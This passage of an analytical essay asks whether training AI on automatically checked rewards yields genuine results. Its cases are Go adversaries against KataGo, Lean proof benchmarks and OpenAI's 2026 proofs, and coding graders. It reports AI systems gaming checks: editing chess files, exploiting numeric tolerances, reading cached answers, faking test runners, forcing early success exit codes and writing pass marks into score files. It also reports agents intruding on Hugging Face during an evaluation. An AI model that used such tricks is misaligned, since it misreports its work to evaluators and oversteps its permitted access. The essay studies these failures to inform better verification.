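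This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a player standing on a box could grip it and move the box too. The visibility test was accurate and the designers wanted to reward hiding, so the fault, if it was one, was in the physics. Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six stages of strategy and say it surprised them. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post about the work, also presents the six strategies as an achievement, but under a separate heading it warns that trained systems quite often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. As with the flipped Lego block, whether box surfing is an achievement or an exploit depends on whether the goal is to find new strategies or to learn skills that would work with real boxes.

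The timing also counts against premise 5, which holds that false positives are easier to reach than real solutions. In this game, the real solution was easier to reach. The seekers learned to use ramps in the ordinary way about 280 million games before they learned to surf, and they started surfing only after the hiders had stopped them from using ramps that way.

### Real wins by weak players

KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, is a harder case for the argument. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the network's parameters. A new adversary would have lost almost every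 game against KataGo at full strength, so the team started it against earlier, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, a setting in which KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary claimed one corner of the board and scattered weak stones through the rest, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, as players do when they have nothing left to gain, and the adversary passed too, ending the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are standard in computer Go, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it, so the adversary won.

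The adversary was otherwise a terrible player. In *Human games*, a set of game records from the project, one of the researchers beats it by 314.5 points in one game and 253.5 in another.

Human players would have scored the adversary's wins as wins for KataGo, because at the end of a game they agree which stones are dead (unable to avoid capture) and remove them before counting. Critics in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, therefore called the attack a technicality. One suggested that KataGo deserved congratulations for playing the way its human users would want.

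Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules they had set for it, and that it had trained on variants of those rules more often than on any other set. They had also switched off the optional features that make it pass more readily against people. One of the researchers added in the forum discussion that KataGo would not have won the published examples under any of the comparable scoring systems it supports. Wang and colleagues still concede on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that KataGo's high estimate of its chances was right "in a way", since it could easily have captured most of the stray stones. KataGo also avoids the trap when it searches far enough to consider what happens if both players pass, which supports the critics.

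Both sides accept that the program applied the rules correctly, but they disagree about whether those rules describe the game people want KataGo to play. Computer Go uses Tromp-Taylor scoring because a program can apply it automatically, whereas human scoring relies on agreement between the players. So even in Go, automating the check slightly changed what it tested.

The second attack worked under any scoring system. The researchers first prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the outcome, and the original adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They then trained a new adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

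More search helped KataGo only a little. The usual measure of search is "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the new adversary won 97.3% of games. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move. Yet this adversary also loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help.

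Each of these wins was valid under the rules, but whether they count as gaming depends on the task. Wang's team wanted a program that could beat KataGo. For that aim, the check was sound and the ring strategy was a discovery. As far as the team knows, nobody had used it in the years since KataGo's release. If the team had wanted a strong Go player, every win would have been a false positive.

KataGo's own training raises a more awkward problem for the argument. The verdicts on its practice games were correct, and training on them produced a superhuman player, as premises 2 and 3 predict. But each verdict covered one game between copies of KataGo, while users wanted a program that plays well against anyone. If both copies share a weakness, they can play millions of games without either one exploiting it.

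Checking a Go program for such blind spots is far harder than checking who won a game. A strategy's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could gain against it. Researchers can calculate this exactly for some small games, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and nobody knows a practical way to confirm that a Go program has no exploitable weakness. Training an adversary can reveal a weakness, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

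Attempts to repair KataGo support this. In December 2022, its developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new KataGo and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated nine rounds of training an attacker with nine of training a defender. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's original design.

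| Go program attacked | Visits per move | Win rate of the ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

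The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the programs searched different amounts and the attackers trained for different lengths of time. But they show that none of the defences stopped a freshly trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. A new adversary could trick that version into giving away two stones at a disastrous moment, and won 91% of games against it at 512 visits.

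The defences did increase the compute that attacks required, and defending against any one fixed attacker took little compute. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, but it lost to new ones whose ring attacks differed in ways a human would find trivial. Tseng's team suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, because a system that practises against a single opponent with the same habits has little reason to explore unfamiliar positions. If they are right, KataGo needs a wider range of opponents, since the verdicts on its games were already correct.

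### Changing the board

AlphaZero could only choose among legal moves, so it could not alter the board or the result. A language model that plays chess by running commands on a computer may be able to. In 2025, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tested several such models against the chess engine Stockfish. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, edited the game's files instead of playing on in a substantial fraction of trials. These included OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried such workarounds only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

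The rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, but the position alone isn't enough to tell whether someone reached it by editing a file. A correct verdict on who won therefore doesn't show whether the player could tamper with the record the scorer reads, or whether winning was what anyone wanted. The narrow set of actions available to AlphaZero protected its training from such tampering.

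The chess study tested finished models and did not train them on the results, so it can't show that rewarding wins teaches a system to tamper. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses that question more closely, with a broader set of tests. It found specification gaming in models from all the leading AI companies, and substantially more of it after reinforcement learning had trained models to reason. Letting a model reason for longer also made it use exploits more often, while standard precautions at the time of use reduced specification gaming but did not eliminate it. Because the researchers had no access to the companies' training environments, they could not tell how much of the behaviour came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

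## Does it hold in mathematics?

A proof can take years to find, but a computer can check it quickly if someone writes it in a formal language. AI researchers widely use Lean, which is both a formal language and a proof checker. A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The kernel's work depends on the proof's length, not on how hard the proof was to find. Apart from rare software bugs, the kernel never accepts an invalid proof.

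The kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. Somebody first has to translate the problem from ordinary language into Lean, a step called formalisation, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation matches what the mathematician meant. A mistranslation is a specification error, and Lean will still accept a valid proof of the mistranslated statement.

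### Learning to prove theorems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues described it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025). They first trained a network on mathematical text, code and human-written Lean proofs. A language model then translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them versions of the same problem.

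AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement. At every step, the network proposed a move, Lean returned what was left to prove, and a search explored the promising continuations. When Lean confirmed a complete proof, the network trained on it. Each step subtracted one point, so shorter proofs scored higher. For the hardest problems, the system also generated many variants and trained on those before returning to the original. It can prove and learn from easier variants even when every attempt at the original fails.

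At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

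These results fit premises 2 and 3. Nobody gave the system the proofs, and the check used to reward it was close to sound. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because the task was to prove the Lean statement given, and a mistranslated problem can still be good practice. They would have mattered at the Olympiad, where the goal was to solve the original problems, so experts translated those by hand.

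### Loose arithmetic in the search for constructions

Solving many open problems means finding an object rather than a proof, such as the densest packing or the largest set with some property. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) reports results on 67 such problems using AlphaEvolve, the guess-and-check system that Wei uses as his main example. A language model writes programs that produce candidate objects, a scoring program rates the objects, and the model then modifies the programs that did best. In most cases, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution, and in several it found a better one.

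AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in the scoring programs. In one case, which Terence Tao described on his blog, the team wanted a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Computers usually store decimals only approximately, so the first scoring program counted two distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices in almost the same place, so the program counted their distances as equal.

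The program was accurate enough to give the right verdict on almost any polygon that a person drew. But the search could move points arbitrarily close together, so even a tiny tolerance was enough to let a false solution through. The problem is worse for open problems, which may have no solution. In that case *p* is zero, and everything an unsound verifier accepts is false.

The team fixed this by using exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding, and interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest error that rounding could have caused. They also made scores pessimistic. For example, the moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described a sofa's path as a list of positions, and a program that checked only those positions would miss a sofa that cut through a wall while moving from one to the next. The team therefore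 counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered Gerver's sofa, the best known shape, and found new designs for variants of the problem.

This is good evidence for the argument, since the same kind of search gamed a loose check and produced real solutions under a strict one. It isn't a controlled comparison, because the two checks were for different problems. Tao also stressed that designing a verifier that AlphaEvolve could not exploit took considerable human effort. Such a scoring program can then run thousands of times with little further effort, but the usual comparison between solving and checking leaves out the effort of writing it.

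### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Ammanamanchi's team looked for mistranslations in five collections of Lean problems used to test and compare provers. They wrote programs to flag suspicious statements and ran them on 13 released versions of the collections, with about 10,000 problems in total. The programs produced 4,833 warnings and, in 398 cases, a formal proof of an error, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

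Neither figure is an error rate, because many warnings are false alarms and several of the versions are copies of one another, so the same flaw can count more than once. Over half of the 398 proven faults are in one collection, ProverBench, where the programs found 199 unsound uses of axioms. In Lean, an axiom is a statement that the user asserts without proof. If a problem file declares its own theorem as an axiom, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing it.

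A Lean statement from an early version of another collection, CombiBench, failed in a subtler way. The original problem, from the 2011 Olympiad shortlist, is about an endless repeating string of the letters *a* and *b*. The string's shortest repeating block has length *N*, which is greater than 2^*n*, and the task is to prove that at least *n* words of a certain kind appear in the string.

1. It assumed that shifting the string by *N* places leaves it unchanged, which is correct.
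2. To express that *N* is the shortest such length, it assumed that no number smaller than *N* has this property.
3. Zero is smaller than *N*, so the second assumption covers zero as well.
4. Shifting any string by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero does have the property.
5. The assumptions therefore contradict each other, and no string satisfies them.
6. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a few lines prove the theorem without mentioning words at all.

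Logicians call such a statement vacuous, because it makes a claim about objects that don't exist. Requiring the smaller number to be positive would repair it. CombiBench has since corrected the problem.

Other mistranslations make a true theorem impossible to prove. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. One problem in the FormalMath collection asks for a proof that every number of the form *a*² + 1 also has the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, because *b* = *a* + 2 always works. For example, *a* = 1 gives 2, and so does *b* = 3, since 9 − 12 + 5 = 2. But Lean computes 9 − 12 as 0 and gets 5. No other value of *b* gives 2 either, so the Lean version is false.

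For a prover in training, a vacuous statement is a false positive and an unprovable one is a false negative, even though the kernel checks both correctly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems by hand and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. Weakened statements raise scores instead, so in a collection that contains both kinds, the errors can offset each other and produce a plausible total.

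The audit also found a failure of the checking itself. In older versions of Lean, `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a useful fact, could leave a gap in the proof without reporting an error. If a second, unrelated fault then stopped Lean before it sent the theorem to the kernel, the usual warning about gaps never appeared and Lean seemed to have accepted the proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. These proofs show that a sound kernel gives no protection when the software around it reports success without sending it the theorem. Ammanamanchi's team also conclude that provers trained in this way will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are too few to support that claim, and they don't show that the model learned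 the trick because training had rewarded it.

### Erdős problem 124

The best-known case of a proof that solved an easier problem involves Problem 124, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It starts with a set of whole numbers *d*, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to 1 or more. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each number at most once.

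The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power (any number to the power zero is 1). If it does, the proof is short. For any power *x* on the list, the powers of *d* smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), so the smaller powers of all the numbers together add up to at least *x* − 1. Each power is therefore at most one more than the sum of all the smaller ones, and every positive whole number can be made by adding entries from a list with this property. With 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16.

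If 1 does not count, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9 and the argument fails at the first step. The problem then also requires that the numbers share no common factor, because powers of even numbers add up only to even totals.

In late 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved the easy version in Lean without human help. Ammanamanchi's team describe this as exploiting a formulation weaker than Erdős intended, which nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof. According to Tao, the error began with Erdős, who stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. If so, the Lean version may have matched a published statement, and the specification error was in Erdős's own papers.

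Aristotle proved the statement it received and had no way of knowing that people wanted a harder one, so it would be a stretch to call this gaming. But the verdict was a false positive for anyone who wanted the harder question answered. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of open problems in Lean, relies on people to review new statements. It also plans to make use of this behaviour by running AlphaProof on them from time to time, since a suspiciously easy proof is a sign of a bad translation.

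### Right answers and wrong reasoning

RLVR on mathematics problems usually involves no proofs. A program compares the model's final answer with a key, and these programs err mainly by rejecting correct answers. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs on answers from a DeepSeek reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on one harder set of problems.

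These false rejections affected stronger models more, because those models solved problems whose answers were more complicated to write down. Using another language model as the verifier recovers many of the wrongly rejected answers, but Huang and colleagues found that some of these verifiers were easy to game. False rejections also make training less effective. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which correcting them raised the trained model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

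False acceptances do occur. One program in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, presumably because it allowed an error of one part in 10,000. The polygon score had the same kind of fault, but this one is much harder to exploit. AlphaEvolve could satisfy its scoring program without coming near a real solution, whereas a model has to almost solve the problem to get an answer that is off by exactly one.

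A correct answer may also rest on bad reasoning. Someone who "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right. Gupta and Joshi note that this is a false positive only if the designers want valid reasoning as well as the right answer. Under an answer key, a lucky guess scores the same as a derivation. The survey also describes models that learned to list the expected labels in a puzzle when their designers wanted them to find the rule behind the labels.

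A better test score does not show that a model has learned from its rewards. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li, Xin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, on rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded one particular wrong answer to each problem. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers produced little or no improvement in most models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

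Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **A habit that training strengthened.** Shao's team noticed that this model often reasons by writing out computer code, even when it can't run the code, and that it is more accurate when it does. After training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to more than 90%, even with spurious rewards. They trace this to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. The limits don't affect common and rare answers equally, so even random rewards can push a model towards what it already tends to do. When the team removed clipping, the gain from random rewards disappeared.
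- **Memorised problems.** In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word more than half the time, but it could not do this for problems published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards improved it. Training may therefore have helped the model retrieve answers that it had already seen.
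- **A starting score that was too low.** Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argued that several papers of this kind had underestimated how well the untrained models could do. If a model first loses points because it presents its answers in the wrong format, learning the format looks like learning mathematics.

All three could be partly right, since the model might recall memorised answers more readily when it writes code. None of them involves gaming, because random rewards offer no pattern to exploit. The experiment matters for claims of discovery because it shows that a rise in true reward after training on a sound check is weak evidence that the check caused it, unless the researchers also train with a useless check or test on problems the model cannot have seen.

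### OpenAI's proofs of 2026

Research problems, unlike competition problems, have no known answers, so only the argument can be checked. In February 2026, OpenAI released attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. It later began publishing Lean proofs alongside its manuscripts. The company's staff helped to formalise arguments that its AI had generated for the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

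On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down. OpenAI said its unreleased model had proved that it can. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

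Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct, but they had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. Lean tests only validity, so if the intended task includes helping people understand fluids, even a perfect check doesn't test the whole task.

The written proof and the Lean proof also differ in several places, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one step, the written proof claims to control a solution's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker than the written claim. In another step, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. Both arguments may be valid, but Lean has not checked the written one.

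A simpler example from the same paper shows how this can happen. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model found the correct factors and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. Lean's acceptance doesn't confirm the original argument, because the model could check only whether its result was a valid proof, not whether it was a faithful translation.

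Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen also thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

The paper also shows that faithfully translating mathematical prose is harder in general than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. This result applies to methods that must work on every possible text, including very ambiguous ones, so a mathematician may still be able to confirm that one particular theorem is translated correctly. Matching a whole argument takes more work and still requires people, even with automation. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool that uses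 language models to match papers to Lean code. In tests on 98 items, the models still mistook some partial matches for complete ones, and the paper recommends that a person confirm each match before anyone relies on it.

OpenAI made its largest release on 6 October, publishing 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and grouping them into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

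OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint adds that the company revised 14 more to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries that the proofs without Lean verification may contain serious errors.

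The two groups of results therefore need different kinds of checking. For a theorem with a complete Lean proof, an expert has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions mean what the manuscript claims, and that the proof adds no axioms of its own. The material to check may take up a page or two of a very long argument. For a theorem without a complete Lean proof, an expert has to follow every step, and a single wrong sign can invalidate the result. The collection as a whole still lacks outside confirmation. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

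OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model couldn't solve. Readers need the number of failures to estimate how far to trust a manuscript that has no Lean proof, because, as with repeated sampling, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends on how many wrong proofs the model produced.

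Even a sound check can't establish where a proof came from. Infobae reports that two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, and that the company denied it. The Lean proof would be equally valid either way, but the result would be less of a discovery if the approach came from the two mathematicians.

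On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's output for two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics and is the subject of another Clay problem. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Other mathematicians can't check the proof until then.

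## Does it hold in code?

Programmers test their code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. They rarely prove it correct. A test suite usually runs in seconds or minutes and needs no human judgement, so it has become the standard verifier for training coding models with RLVR. But tests are much weaker than Lean's kernel, because they check only a sample of what a program does and the program runs during the check.

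A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a test suite might try ten. Suppose the function should return the larger of its two inputs and the tests use (1, 2) and (3, 8). A function that always returns its second input will pass. The tests report correct results for the inputs they try, but they cover so few that a program that passes may fail on all the others.

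A running program can also open files, start other programs and change settings, so it may be able to interfere with the check and pass without working correctly. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked early versions of their own graders before releasing a set of coding tasks. In one successful attack, a background process wrote a passing mark into the file that recorded the score. In another, the submitted code included a fake copy of the test runner that reported every test as passed.

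More test inputs improve coverage but don't stop a program from overwriting its score. To prevent tampering, developers have to isolate the program from the grader, for example by running it under an account that can't read the expected answers or write to the score file.

### Two attempts to make code faster

Speed looks like an ideal reward because a computer can measure it automatically. Two projects announced in 2025 used language models to search for faster code, with very different results.

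One was AlphaEvolve, the system behind the mathematical constructions above, which Google also used on its own software. Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper describes a rule that ranks the machines in a data centre that could run a waiting job. A simulator scored candidate rules on records of past workloads, and the team then tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google put the rule into production and measured its effect across its data centres. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which confirmed the simulation.

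AlphaEvolve also sped up kernels, small programs that each carry out one heavy calculation on a chip. For a matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models, it found a better way to choose the size of the blocks into which the chip splits the matrices. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel for attention, a central calculation in language models, 32% faster. For this kernel, the evaluation compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs, and experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

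The other project was the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used language models to write kernels for Nvidia's chips, and Sakana claimed these ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Outside programmers tried the kernels and found that one with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was slower than the ordinary code. It seemed to read the correct answer from memory that the evaluation program had just used, so it passed the check without doing the calculation. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit that avoided the correctness check in a number of cases, and said it had made the evaluation more robust.

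Timing a program was easy in both projects, so the difficulty of checking doesn't explain their different results. How much the search could change mattered more. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule only ranked machines that were already suitable, and its block sizes changed how the chip did a multiplication without changing which numbers it multiplied. A bad candidate would waste time or resources but wouldn't give wrong results. Sakana's system wrote whole kernels, so only the evaluation program could catch wrong results, and the kernels could access that program's memory.

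Google also had checks that the search could not influence, including the unused workloads, the expert review and production use. Sakana's kernels had a comparable check only after publication, when other people ran them. But Google reported the production figures itself, and a company is more likely to publicise projects that worked.

A speed measurement can mislead even when every output is correct. In the optimisation tasks that Zeng and colleagues designed, a program earns credit only if its output stays the same and its speed-up beats that of a reference solution. One attack on an early version stored the program's outputs and returned them whenever an input was repeated. This made an encryption function 194 times as fast, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The timing was meaningless because the grader kept repeating its inputs, so the grader now alters the input on every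 timed call.

### How often do tests accept wrong code?

Coding agents are language models that can edit files and run commands. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives them 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. For each report, an agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and tests check whether it solves the problem. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many of these tasks have tests that would accept a wrong patch.

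Rajan asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write patches for 49 of the tasks that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and showed it the beginning of the real fix as something to avoid. The first version of the study reported that this worked on 14 tasks, or 28.6%. Rajan later compared the patches with the real fixes and found that the model had submitted the real fix on three of those tasks. The corrected figure is 11 tasks, or 22.4%. One of the exploits checked which function had called it and behaved differently if the caller was one of the tests.

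The more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks on average, or 32.0% when it couldn't see any of the real fix, so the success rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on a broad definition of "wrong". Rajan counted any passing patch that behaved differently from the real fix, but two good fixes can differ in ways that don't matter. Only 21.8% of tasks had a Sonnet 5.5 patch that differed from the real fix on a case the problem report described.

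These results show what a model can do when someone asks it to game the tests. To find out what happens when models are trying to solve the problem, Rajan examined the training data of an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, whose developers had kept only attempts that passed the tests. A reviewing model saw how each of 873 such attempts behaved when run, and judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One had dropped the security checks from a login service. Another recognised the random numbers the test used and looked up the answers in a table the model had written. The shares in two other training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%, and no person checked these labels.

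Other audits have produced much higher estimates. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) as wrong, while another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts.

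Different standards of proof probably account for much of this disagreement. Rajan counted a DeepSWE patch as wrong only if it gave a different result on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed, so 0.9% is a lower bound. Audits that add tests may count too many patches as wrong, because the new tests can be faulty. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the real fix. TestJack discarded tests that rejected the real fix, but a test can accept that fix and still reject a different correct one.

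Weak tests might also inflate the scores of models that were not trying to exploit them. Rajan found that 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed the tasks Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that difference is not evidence of weak tests, however, because Sonnet 5.5 could exploit only tasks that it could pass at all, and those were easier for the other models too. Combining three rounds of attacks left some evidence of an effect beyond this, which Rajan calls modest.

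Writing better tests by hand does not fully solve the problem. DeepSWE's hand-written tests are the strongest official ones that *Veritas* (2026) examined. Yet on 36 of 106 tasks, at least one version of the reference solution with a section removed still received full marks. Some of the missing sections may make little difference to users. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan could still exploit 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. Writing a sound test suite takes much more effort than running one, as Tao's team found with AlphaEvolve's scoring programs.

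Graders for scientific results were harder to exploit. In Terminal-Bench-Science, where agents produce outputs such as fitted measurements and reconstructed maps, an agent with up to an hour per task failed to exploit any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted the correct outputs for 40 tasks. Five graders accepted clearly wrong versions. One gave full marks to a table whose locations had all become "not a number". The attacking agent had tried four of these five tasks and missed the weakness in each. As with KataGo, a failed attack is only weak evidence that a check is sound.

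### Models that get around the tests

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and his colleagues at OpenAI describe training a reasoning model on coding tasks and rewarding it when its code passed the tests. The model learned to tamper with the tests. It ended the program early with an exit code that signalled success, before all the tests had run, or raised an error that made the testing software skip its tests. These tricks worked on many problems and required no progress on the task. The tampering spread while the model was training on the flawed reward, which is direct evidence for premises 1 and 4.

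Finished models also tamper with their tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave recent models software and AI research tasks that it had tried to protect against cheating. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the models tried to raise their scores by modifying the tests or scoring code, or by finding an existing copy of the answer, and they often succeeded. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast kernel, it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, much as Sakana's system had done.

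Access to the scorer seems to have made gaming more common. o3 gamed about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks where it could see the whole scoring program, but under 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed that they knew users would object.

Telling a model to use the intended methods may not stop it from gaming the test. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, compares several prompts. Its table gives a gaming rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt also asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

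Gaming also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. OpenAI agents had also broken into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and METR reported in August that they seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked.

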